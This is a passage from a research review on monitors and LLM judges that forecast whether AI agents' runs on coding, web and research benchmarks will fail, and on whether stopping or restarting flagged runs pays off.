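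These gaps are far smaller than those in the three-step comparison. The two studies used different runs and models, so it's unclear how much the examples or the change of target helped. But Baidya and colleagues show that a judge can perform close to the level of a trained monitor when it predicts eventual failure and has seen what typical runs look like. They also tested on tasks that weren't used for training, which makes the comparison fairer to the judge.

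Cost is a stronger argument for the trained monitor. GPT-5.2 cost about 3 cents per judgement on AppWorld, so checking every turn of a typical 26-turn run would cost almost 80 cents. The monitor was more than 1,000 times cheaper and took about a tenth of a second instead of 3.5 seconds.

Early turns may give judges and monitors little evidence that a run will fail. Three language models rated how much each turn in failed runs contributed to the failure. The first turn with a high rating came, on average, 63% of the way through AppWorld runs and 69% of the way through ALFWorld runs. A person who rated 50 runs and dialogues found a similar pattern. All the raters knew that the run had failed, so a turn that looked decisive to them might have looked harmless to a judge or monitor during the run.

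### The agent's forecasts during the run

Research agents' confidence is a poor early signal partly because the agents often change direction. Li and colleagues found explicit changes of approach in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. For GLM-4.7 on questions of medium difficulty, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.54 just before the last change and 0.82 five steps after it. The pattern was similar for easy and hard questions, so differences in difficulty don't explain it.

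Command-line agents change direction less often, perhaps because they can't easily undo what they have done to files. Halfway through runs on TerminalBench 2.0, three models' confidence predicted whether the run would fail with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78.

Li and colleagues also report severe overconfidence halfway through research tasks, with average confidence of 77% and a success rate of 31%. But in their main prompt they asked how likely the next step was to find useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. An agent could be right to expect a useful search and still fail, so the expected calibration error of 0.46 doesn't measure the quality of a forecast of final success. The finding about ranking is more secure because two other prompts, both about the final answer, gave the same pattern.

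*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tests agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, provides better evidence of early optimism. All eight models predicted almost complete success before they started. Their forecasts fell as they worked but were still too high at the end.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a monitor can score well just by recognising tasks that agents usually fail. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on 147,002 coding runs with many attempts at the same software issues. In the largest dataset, a score based only on how often other attempts had solved the issue reached an AUROC of 0.97 across all runs.

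Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several monitors on what the agent had done in its first 20,000 tokens. By that point, the agent had run a test in 88% of the runs in the largest dataset and edited code in 33%. A monitor that counted actions had an AUROC of about 0.50 for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same issue. A fine-tuned language model with 0.6 billion parameters also had an AUROC of about 0.50 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.51), even though they had trained it on pairs of one successful and one failed attempt at the same issue.

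The signal grows slowly during a run. In the largest dataset, the action-counting monitor reached 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, when only 23% of runs were still going. The language model read at most 4,096 tokens, so a larger model that reads everything might find more signal, but no one has tested a frontier judge on this task.

PrefixGuard may also be predicting eventual failure by recognising the task rather than spotting mistakes. Its monitor trained on about 270 attempts at each of TerminalBench's 89 tasks, and file names or commands could easily identify the task. When the monitor caught a failure there, about 70% of the run remained on average. That is early for a mistake to show, but the monitor could already have recognised the task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

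Similarly, Kaddour and colleagues found that models' own forecasts before an attempt tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than their reviews of finished patches did, although the difference wasn't always significant.

### Labelling the moment a run goes wrong

One response is to ask whether the run has already gone wrong, instead of how it will end. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) object to marking every part of a failed run as failing, since its first steps may be good. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash find the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and they counted every step before it as on track.

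The objection to labelling early steps with a run's final outcome applies if the monitor is meant to detect errors, but the labelling is sound if the monitor is meant to forecast failure. If 40% of runs with the same opening fail, a monitor trained on outcomes will learn to predict a 40% chance of failure from that opening, which is correct.

With the new labels, Pan and colleagues trained a logistic regression monitor on 2,183 web runs, using 31 simple features such as repeated actions, loops and errors. On held-out tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.85 across five agents and two benchmarks, compared with 0.54 to 0.69 for the agents' stated confidence. The monitor's AUROC may partly reflect how far a run has progressed, because later steps are more likely to come after the error.

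The labels are a judge's verdicts. In a check of 150 runs, Gemini placed the error within one step of the human label 80% of the time. *AgentForesight* (2026) likewise trains a model with 7 billion parameters to find the decisive error while a team of agents is still working. In one published case, the model found the faulty step when DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash didn't, but a single case is weak evidence about error rates.

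### Acting on a warning

Even a correct warning may not justify stopping the agent. Srinivasan and colleagues used their recorded runs to simulate a rule that stopped the lower-scoring half of runs after 20,000 tokens and restarted them, with a total limit of 75,000 tokens. In their largest dataset, the agent solved 46.2% of issues when left alone and 41.5% under the rule. For another agent, the solve rate fell from 28.7% to 20.7%. Letting the agent continue solved more issues at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 cases they tried across different limits and thresholds.

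For two of the four agents, the monitor's choices beat stopping the same number of runs at random, by up to 2 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from stopping more often on hard issues, where runs were less likely to succeed. Choosing the worse attempts at the same issue added at most a quarter of a percentage point. *StopLoss* (2026), which trains agents to stop early, therefore reports how many successful runs it cut short alongside the savings.

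Restarting works better if the new attempt keeps the old one's work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines a small failure monitor with a restart that keeps the agent's code edits. Srinivasan and colleagues report that this raised one agent's solve rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch gave 66.8%. With research agents, Li and colleagues got better results from retrying finished runs that ended with low confidence than from interrupting runs to make the agent reconsider.

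All these remedies return the task to the same agent. A monitor that recognises only that a task is hard could be more useful to a company that can pass hard tasks to a person or a stronger model. But if the request alone shows that a task is hard, the company could pass it on before the agent starts.
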